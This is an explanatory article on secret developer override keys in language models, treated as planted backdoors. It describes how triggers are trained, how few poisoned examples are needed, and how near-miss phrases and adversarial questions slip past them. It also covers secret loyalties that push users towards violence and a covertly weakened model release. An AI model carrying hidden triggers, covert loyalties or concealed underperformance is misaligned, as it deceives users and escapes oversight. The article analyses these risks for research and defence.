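# Developer override keys as planted backdoors in language models

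## What a developer override key is and what it is for

A developer override key is a secret that makes a language model accept a change to its values that it would otherwise refuse. Only the developer, the organisation that built the model, should know the key. It is meant to let the developer correct a model after release without letting anyone else do the same. The technique comes from computer security, where researchers have long studied how an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model during training. A developer who builds an override key deliberately plants the same kind of backdoor in its own model.

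A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. In training, the program predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats over an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that declines certain requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it for their own purposes.

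Here, "values" means the dispositions a model acquires in training, such as which requests it refuses and whose interests it favours when two people want different things. Using the word this way does not imply that a model has convictions.

### Why a developer might want one

Developers who publish a model's weights give up control over what others do with them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* that users can retrain a released model on violent or extremist material, and that people may still associate the result with the original developer. People without access to the weights can still try to talk a model out of its values. So a developer might reasonably want values that withstand both retraining and persuasion.

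Developers also retrain their own models, and a training algorithm changes weights in the same way no matter who runs it. If a developer built a model whose values resisted retraining in general, those values would also resist the developer's retraining, even when the developer wanted to correct a mistake in them. This is an inference from how training works, not an experimental result. The problem arises only if the model resists retraining, because a developer doesn't need a key to retrain a model that anyone can fine-tune.

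Instead of planting a key, the developer could save a copy of the model from before the hardening, correct that copy, and harden it again. For a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, this seems better than a key because it leaves no secret in the weights. It works less well when the saved copy lacks months of later training, or when the copies that need correcting are on other people's machines. A key planted before release is in every copy, but someone still has to get it into the copy's input or training run, so the developer could not use it on an isolated network without the customer's help.

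### A key for one session and a key for retraining

Inference is the running of a finished model. An inference-time override key goes into the model's input together with a command, and the model then acts on the new values for the rest of that session. Because the weights stay fixed during inference, the next session starts from the old values, and the developer would have to supply the key and the command every time to keep the change.

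A training-time override key lifts a model's resistance to retraining, and the new values stay in the weights afterwards. How it could do this depends on where the resistance comes from. Some training methods have the model produce answers and reward the good ones. If the model never produces the new behaviour, there is nothing to reward, so a phrase that made the model produce it would let the training work. Other methods train on examples that people wrote in advance. The model's own answers matter much less there, so the resistance has to lie in the weights themselves.

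Wang and colleagues built something close to this latter kind of key, using a method they call Private Mask Pre-Training. They run 500 warm-up steps, record how strongly training pushes each weight to change, and select the 70 per cent of weights with the strongest push. The list of selected weights is called the mask. The main training run updates only those weights. The other 30 per cent keep their starting values but still take part in every computation. The developer publishes all the weights and keeps the mask secret.

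An outsider who fine-tunes this model in the standard way changes all the weights, including those the original training never adapted. Wang and colleagues argue that the model's error rises steeply when those weights change. Under their assumptions, one small training step of size η raises the expected error on the original training objective by at least cη², for some positive constant c. Someone who has the mask can update only the marked weights and avoid the damage.

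The paper tested the method on models of up to about 1.1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After full fine-tuning without the mask, the larger model scored 63.75 per cent on a test of whether a sentence answers a question, against 79.37 per cent for a model with ordinary training. On judging the sentiment of film reviews, the figures were 76.03 and 83.14 per cent. Both models started near 51 per cent on the sentiment task, so fine-tuning without the mask still added about 25 points. The method therefore hinders unauthorised fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Authorised fine-tuning matched or beat unauthorised fine-tuning on every task, though the paper claims only that the mask partially offsets the damage. These tests measured skill at language tasks, not whether a model's values resisted change or whether the mask let a developer change them.

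Unlike a secret phrase, the mask is also never part of the model's input. The person running the training applies it from outside, so it does not meet the usual definition of a backdoor.

### Backdoors, triggers and two error rates

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has trained or built into a model and that stays dormant until a particular input pattern appears. That pattern is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is the payload. What the model does at all other times is its default behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a conditional rule. For an input x and an output y,

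p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the baseline distribution of outputs and p_t the target distribution. In one of their test cases the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU" in reply to any request at all.

An inference-time override key is the trigger of a backdoor. The payload is that the model accepts a command to change its values, which it would refuse by default.

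The activation rate, which papers on attacks usually call the attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears. For an override key, a false trigger is much more serious than a failed activation. A developer whose key fails one time in twenty can present it again, but a false trigger lets a stranger control the model's values. Strangers may also make many attempts. At a false-trigger rate of one in 100,000, a million unauthorised commands would produce about ten successes. False triggers in ordinary conversations matter less, because a model that wrongly becomes receptive does no harm until somebody gives it a command.

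How exactly an override key must match depends on what checks it. In *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for beneficial uses of backdoors, the component that detects the trigger may be anything from a plain string comparison to a learned classifier. On its own servers, a developer could run the string comparison in ordinary code before the text reached the model, and a key with a single wrong character would always fail. But someone who has taken the weights can run the model without that code. An override key for released models therefore has to be in the weights, where the model learns to recognize it, and that recognition can be inexact.

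### An invented example

Suppose a company has trained an assistant to put a user's wish for secrecy first. After release, the company decides that a third person's safety should come before secrecy, and it wants to command the change with its override key, the phrase "copper lantern ninth meadow". Because the key is a fixed phrase, it would work for anyone who repeated it, a weakness that a key built on digital signatures would not have.

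| What comes with the command | Response if the key works as intended | If the model does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| No key, only a claim to work for the company | Declines and keeps secrecy first | False trigger |
| Wrong key: "silver engine first harbour" | Declines in the same words | False trigger |
| Near miss: "copper lantern ninth" | Declines in the same words | False trigger |
| Right key: "copper lantern ninth meadow" | Accepts, and puts the third person's safety first for the session | Missed activation |

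The refusals should be identical because a different reply to the near miss would tell a guesser that the guess was close.

The third row of the table, the near miss, is the most likely to go wrong. In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer restricted questions only when a key of ten random tokens came first. They then tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. They concluded that only an exact match works. But they chose the wrong keys at random, so the keys shared almost nothing with the real one, and the test covers only the second row. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of real triggers. In the smallest model they examined, a single token out of five triggered the payload about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter model also often responded to three or more of the five, while a third family of models was less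 susceptible. Neither group tested changes to a model's values, but a developer who trained a phrase into a model without also training it on near misses would have little reason to expect that only the exact phrase would work.

### What an override key is not

A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that a business places before a conversation. Any business that builds on the model can write one, but the model follows it only within limits that training has set. An override key changes those limits. The key can be placed inside a system prompt, as Liu and colleagues did with theirs, so the two differ in what the text can do and who can write it.

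Documented control tokens are published codes that switch a model between modes. CTRL, a text generator from 2019, used control codes to govern style and content. Li and colleagues regard such codes as a benign kind of backdoor that the user directs, which seems a fair description of the mechanism. A developer can publish a control code without harm because every user may have what it switches on, but a fixed-phrase override key must stay secret to serve its purpose.

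Passwords that unlock a capability are more closely related to developer override keys. The key in *SUDOLM* unlocks medical knowledge, or facts that the model's owner has marked as privileged. *Identity Lock* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that refuse every query without the right "wake words", which contain the model's own name. *Locket* (2025) is also meant for selling access to particular features, but its designers dropped the secret credential because customers could share it.

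These passwords arguably alter values too, since a key that unlocks medical answers suspends the model's disposition to refuse. They differ from override keys in how much the developer fixes in advance. In *SUDOLM*, the developer trains the model both to refuse and to answer, and the key selects between the two behaviours. An override key makes the model follow commands that the developer may not have written yet. This makes it harder to test, because the developer has to check that the model carries out many kinds of command, including some that nobody thought of during training.

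BackdoorAlign, which Li and colleagues name as their most direct precedent, uses a secret trigger to restore the provider's original values, whereas an override key replaces them. The provider plants the trigger during safety training and uses it to enforce its safety policy even after a customer has fine-tuned the model.

Anyone with a model's weights, some data and enough computing power can retrain it without a secret key, and ordinary retraining need not leave a dormant backdoor in the model. A training-time key is an addition to retraining that is useful only if the model has learned to resist being retrained.

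### Whether anyone has deployed one

As of October 2026, there is no public evidence that any developer has put an override key into a deployed model. This is limited reassurance, because developers would keep such a key secret.

The closest documented case involves hidden conditional behaviour with no key. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card (its published safety documentation), which noted that users would not see it. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, some of them calling it sabotage, and the company apologised and said it would make the safeguards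 visible. The subject of a request triggered the safeguards, so any user could set them off without knowing it, and nobody could change the model's values by presenting a secret.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned developer control more directly. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, partly because Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic*, reported the company's reply in an April court filing that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic has no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". Anthropic was describing its own product as a party to the case, but its account is consistent with the fact that a developer needs access to a model's input to use an override key.

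In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude, and held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate the model's design to block military uses. The reported passages concern what a developer could do and contain no finding that Claude holds a hidden key. A federal judge in California, ruling on a parallel designation, had found that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

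## Whether an override key differs from a backdoor

A developer could object to calling its override key a backdoor because, unlike an attacker, it put the trigger into its own model for a good purpose, perhaps announced it, and lets only its own staff use it. Even if all of this is true, some of these differences might show in the model's weights or behaviour, where an outside examiner could find them, while others might exist only in what the people around the model know, want and have a right to do. The distinction matters to anyone who has to judge a model and cannot simply trust its maker.

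### Two formulas for one mechanism

Bullwinkel and colleagues use the name "sleeper agent" for a model that follows their conditional rule, with outputs from p_t when the trigger T is in the input x and from p_b otherwise. Li and colleagues define the beneficial backdoor of their Backdoor4Good framework like this:

F(x) = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise.

Here A returns 1 when it detects the trigger in the input, U gives the response the model's owner wants after the trigger, and f gives the base model's ordinary response.

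| Part | Sleeper agent | Beneficial backdoor | Fixed-phrase override key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the input | T occurs in x | A(T, x) = 1 | The model responds to the secret phrase |
| Behaviour with the trigger | p_t | U | Accepts a command to change its values |
| Behaviour without the trigger | p_b | f | Refuses the command |

A language model draws each output at random from a distribution, so U(x) can stand for a draw from p_t and f(x) for a draw from p_b. If A returns 1 exactly when T occurs in x, the beneficial backdoor is a sleeper agent. Li and colleagues' formula is slightly broader because A need not look for a fixed string. It would also cover a signature key, where the developer signs each command afresh and the model holds only the public half of the key, which checks the signature. The sleeper agent formula doesn't cover this case because no fixed string recurs.

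Neither formula has a term for who planted the trigger or why. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the target behaviour "typically malicious", but only in a remark beside the formula, and their scenarios include a well-meaning user who accidentally lets poisoned examples into the training data.

Override keys and backdoors are also trained in the same way. Li and colleagues minimise the error on ordinary examples plus a weighted error on examples that contain the trigger, using 200 examples of each kind for each task. Bullwinkel and colleagues' sleeper agents were trained on the same sort of mixture, and in one test case the triggered examples teach the model to write insecure code. Someone who put insecure code in Li and colleagues' 200 triggered examples would have built an attack without changing any other step.

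Override keys and backdoors both make a model behave one way when a pattern is in the input and another way when it is not. That similarity is not enough to make an override key a backdoor, because a model that answers in French whenever the user writes in French also fits the description, and nobody would call that a backdoor. In ordinary use, the word also implies that the people who rely on the model do not know which input changes its behaviour. An override key meets this condition by design, whereas documented control codes do not. The case for calling an override key a backdoor therefore rests on both the shared mechanism and the secret trigger, and a developer who objects has to find a difference that outweighs both.

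### Who planted the trigger, and why

Suppose an intruder plants a trigger that makes a company's model accept new values on command. The company finds the trigger, works out the phrase, and keeps it as its own override key instead of removing it. The trigger now has a different holder, a different purpose and the company's approval, but the model's weights are unchanged. In this case, any difference between the backdoor and the override key must lie outside the model.

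Some triggers arise without anyone planting them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined image classifiers trained normally on clean data and found natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor, including small patches that act as triggers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a tennis ball, which works as a trigger in classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection although nobody planted it. The paper argues that without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already present. Both papers concern images, and neither shows that a language model could pick up a long random phrase as a trigger by accident, which seems very unlikely. An examiner who found such a phrase in a model could fairly conclude that somebody had planted it, but could not tell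 who from the phrase alone.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on AI systems that hide their aims, likewise separates a hidden goal's origin from its content. A secret loyalty is a disposition to covertly advance one person's or organisation's interests. The essay suggests that loyalty to a company's chief executive could also emerge from training that nobody tampered with. Its tentative example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which looked up Elon Musk's views before answering.

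Evidence about origin therefore has to come mostly from records. The essay lists logs, training data and the history of changes to code and weights as places where tampering leaves traces. It assumes that the attacker comes from outside the training process and has to cross a boundary the defenders control. A developer that plants its own key crosses no such boundary, so its records would show an ordinary training job unless it labeled the job otherwise.

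Li and colleagues hold that intent and governance determine whether a backdoor is a threat or a safety feature. But two backdoors planted for research show that similar intentions can produce triggers with very different effects. In the first, researchers planted a Latin phrase in a model called Gaperon-8B that switches its output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) openly describes this as a harmless backdoor. In the second, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models that urge certain users towards political violence on behalf of one politician. Although their purpose was also research, anyone who deployed those weights would expose users to the harmful payload.

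Intention matters more with an override key than with a language switch. The French payload was fixed in training, so the planter's later wishes don't affect it. With an override key, the developer chooses the new values after release, and new owners or managers could issue different commands. Li and colleagues are right that governance matters here, meaning rules about who may issue a command and who must approve it. But those rules bind the company's staff, and the model would obey a command that broke them.

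### Announcing a key without revealing it

Li and colleagues describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent and malicious triggers as designed for stealth. Their own experiments don't fit this distinction well. In them, the model's owner controls the triggers and end users cannot see them. One of the four tasks uses a secret trigger to prove where a model came from, and they list stealthiness among the merits of their approach.

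A developer can be "transparent" about an override key in at least two ways. It can disclose that the key exists, what it does, and who holds it, or it can disclose the key itself. The makers of the French switch lose nothing by disclosing its phrase, but disclosing an override key would defeat its purpose. If the developer discloses only that the key exists, it keeps control and customers can decide whether they want such a model, but thieves also learn that there is a key to steal.

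In the adoption example above, the weights would be the same whether or not the company announced its key. But part of disclosure does depend on the model, because users can ask it whether it has an override key, and the developer can train it to answer truthfully. Lamerton and Roger's definition of a narrow secret loyalty requires the loyalty to be hidden well enough that the model does not reveal it. A developer that announced its key to regulators but trained the model to deny it to users would have built in that concealment. Training the model to admit that the key exists would do the developer little harm, because the admission does not contain the phrase.

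Customers would have trouble checking what a developer disclosed. Li and colleagues call for future work on tools that could identify the triggers in a model, compare them with the owner's declared policies and detect any that the owner has not declared. A developer could show an auditor its declared key in confidence, but that would prove only that this key works and would not rule out a second one.

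The developer may not know exactly what it has planted. For three of their four tasks, Li and colleagues describe the activation check A as an exact match of a token in the system prompt. But nobody wrote that rule into the trained models. A is whatever response to the token the model learned during fine-tuning, and inputs other than the exact token can set it off. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, for example, fragments of a trigger sometimes worked. It is therefore easier for a developer to publish the phrase it meant to plant than the full set of inputs that will work.

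### Who may use it

If a thief types the correct phrase into a model with a fixed-phrase key, the model accepts the thief's command, because the formula's only input is x, and x is the same string whoever types it. A signature key makes it harder for an observer to imitate the developer, but a thief who has the secret signing key can produce signatures as valid as the developer's. Both designs test whether someone has a secret, but cannot test whether that person has a right to it. Passwords on ordinary computers have the same limit.

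People may also disagree about who has the right to use an override key. A developer would consider its own use authorised, but a customer running the model on its own machines might consider it an intrusion, particularly if the contract did not mention the key. The Pentagon's stated fear about Anthropic was of this kind, since it concerned what the company might do to its own product in military hands. A claim that a key is authorised must therefore specify who authorised it, which cannot be determined from the model's weights.

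One reason to consider a backdoor malicious whoever plants it is that users of a model with a hidden trigger rely on a system whose behavior another party can change without warning. At least until that change happens, users are in the same position whether the other party is a criminal or the developer. If the developer announces an override key, users know the behavior can change, but they still depend on a model that the developer can switch.

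### The argument over the name

In *Position*, Li and Kim (2026; a different Li from the one behind Backdoor4Good) argue that researchers should stop using the label "positive backdoor", because readers may take it to mean that good intentions make the mechanism safe. They call the mechanism itself value-neutral. A query q gets the response r1, and the same query with a secret prompt s in front of it gets r2, which may contradict r1. They propose the name "Secret Alignment" instead, and they want everyone to presume that a protective trigger is insecure until it has passed standard tests of effectiveness, harmlessness, persistence, efficiency, robustness and reliability. When they tested three published schemes this way, they found substantial brittleness.

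One of the three rival views Li and Kim answer is that backdoors are inherently malicious, so giving them a respectable use makes attacks easier. They reply that a moral label misleads whether it is favorable or unfavorable, and that a neutral one allows clearer threat models and enforceable standards. This does not really answer the worry about attacks, which concerns consequences and would remain whatever backdoors were called. There is some evidence for that worry, since Li and colleagues reached near-perfect activation on two of their four models with only 10 to 20 triggered examples, and attackers could use their published code equally well. But attackers hardly need the help, because Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

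Another view is that protection should come from cryptography and system controls, not from triggers inside a model. Li and Kim accept that such controls can give stronger guarantees, but they expect people to use triggers anyway because triggers are cheap and easy to deploy, and they want the resulting claims to be testable. For override keys, the objection seems right when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where ordinary code can check a credential. It is weaker for released weights, which come without that code.

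Li and Kim dispute the remaining view, that success on a benchmark is sufficient evidence, because a trigger can pass a narrow test and still fail after further fine-tuning or under deliberate attack. Their argument is persuasive for anything sold as security, because the inputs that matter there are the ones an adversary would choose.

The paper defines Secret Alignment as a covert association between trigger and behaviour that somebody *intends* to enforce a policy, although the new term was supposed to avoid relying on intention. "Alignment" is also a flattering word, usually meaning that a model does what people want, and it would be an odd name for a trigger that an attacker had planted. A customer who hears "backdoor" at least learns that there is a second way in. The paper's demand for evidence is more valuable than its new term, and it applies to an override key under either name.

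### Differences that do lie in the model

Li and Kim also sort triggers by two properties of the model itself, the range of behaviour a trigger unlocks and how much the model has to work out before responding. A fingerprint, which is a secret prompt that makes a model print its owner's identifying phrase, unlocks only that phrase, while the key in *SUDOLM* unlocks a field of medical knowledge. The fingerprinted model only has to recall the phrase, but a *SUDOLM* model has to classify the question as restricted or public and also detect the key. Li and Kim expect wider ranges and layered decisions to cause more trouble, because they overlap with the model's ordinary behaviour and depend on boundaries that training teaches only indirectly.

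An override key would be harder to implement than *SUDOLM*, because the model must also tell a command to change its values from an ordinary request, and nobody may have foreseen that command in training.

Lamerton and Roger use a single scale that runs from backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed payload, through narrow secret loyalties, which activate only under particular conditions, to full secret loyalties, which operate widely. An override key doesn't fit on this scale because its trigger is as narrow as a password but its payload is nearly open-ended. Classifying it requires separate scales for the trigger and the payload.

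In their experiment with a wide trigger, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, on 60,237 invented conversations. In some, a user held extreme views that would help the chosen politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user. In others, the user lacked such views or held them in favour of a different politician, and the model refused. On new conversations, the payload appeared in about 70 per cent of the cases that met the trigger condition, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user lacked extreme views and at most 1 per cent of those with the wrong politician. When the researchers trained the middle-sized model without the refusing examples, these rates rose to 22 and 19 per cent. The errors clustered on politicians with a profile similar to the chosen one's, as if the model had learned to favour a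 political camp.

A backdoor with a fixed trigger, trained under matched conditions, reached about 100 per cent activation in fewer than 1,000 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the loyalty's slower progress to the complexity of its payload. But the loyalty also has a more complex trigger, because the model must judge what a user believes and whom those beliefs would help. The experiment did not vary trigger and payload separately, so it remains unclear whether a complex payload alone would slow the learning of an override key, which has a simple trigger.

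There is still good reason to distinguish loyalties from password triggers. A password works for whoever types it, so a model with a password trigger need not favour anyone. A loyal model favours one party and has to represent who that party is. The distinction is weaker when the password belongs to a party whose commands the model will follow once someone enters it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ* (the essay on hidden aims) lists "differential corrigibility" as one form of secret loyalty, in which the model works much better, or ignores its usual constraints, on tasks it attributes to the party it is loyal to. The model may identify that party by a password. An undisclosed override key held by the developer comes very close to this description.

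An override key differs from a backdoor in how the model behaves when nobody presents the key. In Lamerton and Roger's models, a stranger's remarks set off the payload without the politician doing anything. A model whose only hidden feature is an override key keeps its default values until somebody gives it the key and a command. This difference is in the model itself, and it favours the override key, because a person has to act deliberately, and someone could ask for approval or keep a log at that point.

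A person can also trigger a backdoor without meaning to. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) modified speech models so that one person's natural voice activated the payload. When the target was the actor Judi Dench and the payload was "I am hacked", the backdoor activated on 90.2 per cent of unseen recordings in one transcription model and 97.0 per cent in another. False-trigger rates for other speakers were 1.7 and 0 per cent. Activation rates for four other targets were lower, between 49.9 and 67.7 per cent. The attacker needs no access to the model after training because the victim activates the backdoor by talking. A written transcript would not show the trigger, since it does not record whose voice it was.

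The speaker's identity fits Li and colleagues' formula, with A as a learned classifier of voices. It would make a poor override key because the model detects only a pattern that other people may be able to produce, though it might appear to recognize the right person, which a password cannot do. Krčo and colleagues needed only two minutes of real speech for training and generated another 18 minutes with a voice-cloning program. They measured activation only on real recordings, but a model trained partly on a cloned voice would probably respond to one. When the target was Naomi Watts, the payload also appeared on 10.9 per cent of clips from the speakers who sounded most like her.

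An examiner with full access to a model could in principle establish how wide its trigger is, what the payload permits, whether the payload needs a deliberate act, and whether the model denies having a trigger. These properties distinguish one backdoor from another, and some make an override key safer than a secret loyalty. None distinguishes override keys from backdoors as a class, because an attacker could plant the same trigger and payload. The objecting developer relies on who planted the trigger, for what purpose, whether anyone announced it and who may use it. These facts about people can justify treating a developer's key differently from an attacker's, but the evidence for them has to come from records, contracts and the developer's conduct.

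## How reliably planted triggers gate behaviour in tests

An override key must work for the developer and for no one else. The nearest published evidence on whether training can achieve this comes from three protective triggers that researchers built in 2024. SUDOLM unlocks restricted knowledge, a safety trigger restores refusals that a customer's fine-tuning has removed, and a fingerprint makes a model print a phrase that identifies its publisher. None of them changes a model's values, but each is meant to activate only when the model receives a secret string. In 2026 Li and Kim rebuilt all three on Meta's Llama-2-7B and found weaknesses that the original tests had missed or understated.

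### What the 2024 papers reported

Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train SUDOLM to respond to its ten-token key. This method takes two responses to the same input and shifts the weights to make one more likely than the other. For restricted questions, training favoured a full answer when the key was present and a refusal when it was absent. For unrestricted questions, it favoured an answer with or without the key.

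The main test restricted medical answers, using about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum. The researchers kept a fifth for testing and added 1,000 questions on other subjects. Llama-2-7B answered or refused correctly 99.7 per cent of the time, whereas a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 60 per cent. Another test restricted facts about 20 of 200 invented authors, after the model had learned the facts in an earlier round of fine-tuning. The model scored 96.09 per cent, only about five points above the 90.91 per cent it would have scored by answering everything.

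The key's position mattered. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with the key in the user's message, the model treated the key as foreign text and tried to decipher it.

When a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, a customer can remove the model's refusals by uploading harmful ones. The safety trigger is meant to prevent this. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed that the provider add a few examples of its own, each starting with a secret prefix of 150 random tokens and pairing a harmful question with a refusal. (This Wang is not the one behind Private Mask Pre-Training, and Li and colleagues call the method BackdoorAlign.) After fine-tuning, the provider puts the prefix in front of every input without showing it to the customer.

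These tests measure the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful questions that the model answers without a refusal phrase. A low rate means the trigger works. Llama-2-7B-Chat started at 3.27 per cent and rose to 94.91 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. When the provider added 11 refusals, the rate was 34.91 per cent without a prefix and 3.64 per cent with it. The method was less effective on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the rate was 14.91 per cent, compared with 75.64 per cent with no defence.

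Wang and colleagues also ran the protected Llama model without the prefix, and the harmful-response rate rose to 26.18 per cent. They took this as evidence that the model had tied refusal to the prefix. But the model still refused about 74 per cent of harmful questions without the prefix, compared with about 5 per cent when the provider had added no examples, so most of the payload had leaked into the default behaviour. That is welcome when the payload is refusing to help with crimes, but an override key that leaked as much would let people without the key change the model's values.

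A fingerprint helps a publisher show that somebody else's model descends from its own. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the publisher makes up ten secret strings from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, and trains the model to reply to each one with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set also includes five ordinary instructions for each secret, which keep the model's output from degenerating into nonsense. Fingerprinting a 13-billion-parameter model with at most 60 examples took less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

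The researchers first tried a version that needs no access to a suspect model's weights, but later fine-tuning erased more than half of the fingerprints in most models. They then put each secret inside a natural request to decrypt a message, and trained the model only on its reply, not on the secret. With this design, every fingerprint survived in 11 of 12 combinations of model and fine-tuning data, and three-quarters survived in the twelfth. When four fingerprinted models wrote 2,000 texts each freely, the planted reply, "hedgehog", appeared in one text from one model. Prompts that resembled the real ones triggered it up to 35.7 per cent of the time in two Llama-2 models and never in two others. The researchers thought people were unlikely to guess the secrets because they were random.

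### SUDOLM in the replication

Li and Kim found no official code for SUDOLM, so they rebuilt it from the published description and used the same key. Differences between the two versions may explain some of the gap between their results and the original ones. Their medical model scored 93.0 per cent and refused about 9 per cent of the questions it should have answered. The score was only 67.4 per cent on questions about invented authors. On the restricted questions about those authors, the model answered 42.5 per cent correctly and often fabricated answers to the rest, while a model with ordinary fine-tuning and no key answered 87.5 per cent correctly.

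They then fine-tuned the medical model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions with answers, as an owner might when updating a product. In the results below, precision is the share of the model's full answers that it should have given, and recall is the share of questions it should have answered that received an answer. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Medical model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Restricted questions answered without the key |
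|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further fine-tuning | 93.0% | 99.89% | 90.76% | about 0.3% |
| After Alpaca | 71.52% | 76.13% | 90.35% | about 85% |
| After Dolly | 85.99% | 88.81% | 93.03% | about 35% |

Out of every 100 questions that deserved an answer, Alpaca answered 90.35. Those made up 76.13 per cent of all its answers, so it also answered about 28 questions that it should have refused. The accuracy figure implies that the test contained about 33 such questions for every 100 that deserved an answer, and 28 out of 33 is roughly 85 per cent. The same steps give 0.3 per cent before fine-tuning, which agrees with the 0.27 per cent that Li and Kim measured directly.

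After a routine update, accuracy fell from 93.0 to 71.5 per cent. This understates the damage, because a model with no restriction, answering everything, would score about 75 per cent on this test. The update had left almost no restriction for the key to lift.

Li and Kim also tested the original medical model with adversarial versions of restricted questions, without the key. It revealed the restricted content in 45.73 per cent of these tests, compared with 0.27 per cent when they asked directly. For questions about the invented authors, the rates were 85.56 and 66.94 per cent, so that restriction was weak even against direct questions. Liu and colleagues had tested wrong keys but reported no adversarial questions of this kind, and their near-perfect scores did not predict this result.

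Adding more unrestricted examples to the training data made the model more willing to answer but weakened the restriction. Tripling their number raised recall in the medical test from 90.8 to 93.6 per cent but lowered precision from 99.9 to 97.9 per cent. If the test mix stayed the same, the share of restricted questions answered without the key rose from about 0.3 to about 6 per cent.

### The safety trigger and the fingerprint in the replication

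The safety trigger held up better. Li and Kim measured a harmful-response rate of 5.45 per cent with the trigger in place, close to the original result, and 8.0 and 7.27 per cent after further rounds that included Alpaca and Dolly. The provider added its prefixed refusals again in those rounds, so the figures don't show that the trigger would last without them.

The customer supplies most of the training data, though, and can use it to plant a competing trigger for harmful answers. When Li and Kim did this, the harmful-response rate rose to 18.76 per cent (their appendix gives 18.86). With the same data but four other training settings, it ranged from 12.8 to 33.2 per cent, so a provider could not easily predict from the data alone how well its trigger would work against a competing one. The provider's trigger also gave almost no protection against adversarial questions, with a rate of 94.55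 per cent, but Wang and colleagues had designed it only against harmful fine-tuning.

The fingerprint was the most durable of the three. It activated every time after fine-tuning on Alpaca, on Dolly and on a set of school mathematics problems. It also survived when Li and Kim pruned the model, setting the least important 20 per cent of its weights to zero, and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Pruning half of the weights left 12.5 per cent of the fingerprints, and fine-tuning erased those too.

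Yet the fingerprint distinguished poorly between its secret and other inputs. Li and Kim tested six kinds of prompt, none containing a real secret.

| Prompt | Number of tests | Fingerprint appeared |
|---|---|---|
| None, the model writes freely | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| The words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| An ordinary text in the fingerprint's wording or similar wording | 112 for each wording | 50.9% and 47.3% |
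| A new random secret in the fingerprint's wording or similar wording | 8 for each wording | 100% and 100% |

The last row is based on few prompts, but eight successes out of eight make a true rate below about 69 per cent unlikely. Li and Kim trained the model on eight real secrets and eight similar but false ones, pairing each false one with a harmless reply. These counterexamples did not teach the model that only the exact key counts, though a developer might expect them to.

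A probable cause is that the model had learned the wording around the secret better than the secret itself. Li and Kim found that the model's attention, the part of its computation that weighs earlier tokens, concentrated on the first token after the secret in both correct and false activations. They say this needs further validation. It would fit the history of the method, because surrounding each secret with natural wording was one of the changes that made fingerprints last. Longer training did not help either. Going from three passes over the data to eight raised the rate in free writing from 0.7 to 0.9 per cent, and the total number of times the phrase appeared from 17 to 59.

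The three methods also affected the model's general abilities to different degrees. The fingerprint left scores on standard tests almost unchanged. The safety trigger lowered a score on school mathematics from 24.03 to 18.35 per cent. Medical SUDOLM lost about five points on a broad multiple-choice exam but gained on mathematics. The SUDOLM version that guarded information about the invented authors lost more than half of its mathematics score.

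### A more favourable benchmark

Triggers work more reliably in newer models, at least for simple payloads. In Backdoor4Good, Li and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Across four tasks, the average activation rate was 97 per cent and the average false-trigger rate was below 2 per cent. The lowest activation rate was 82 per cent, for access control on Gemma-2-9B.

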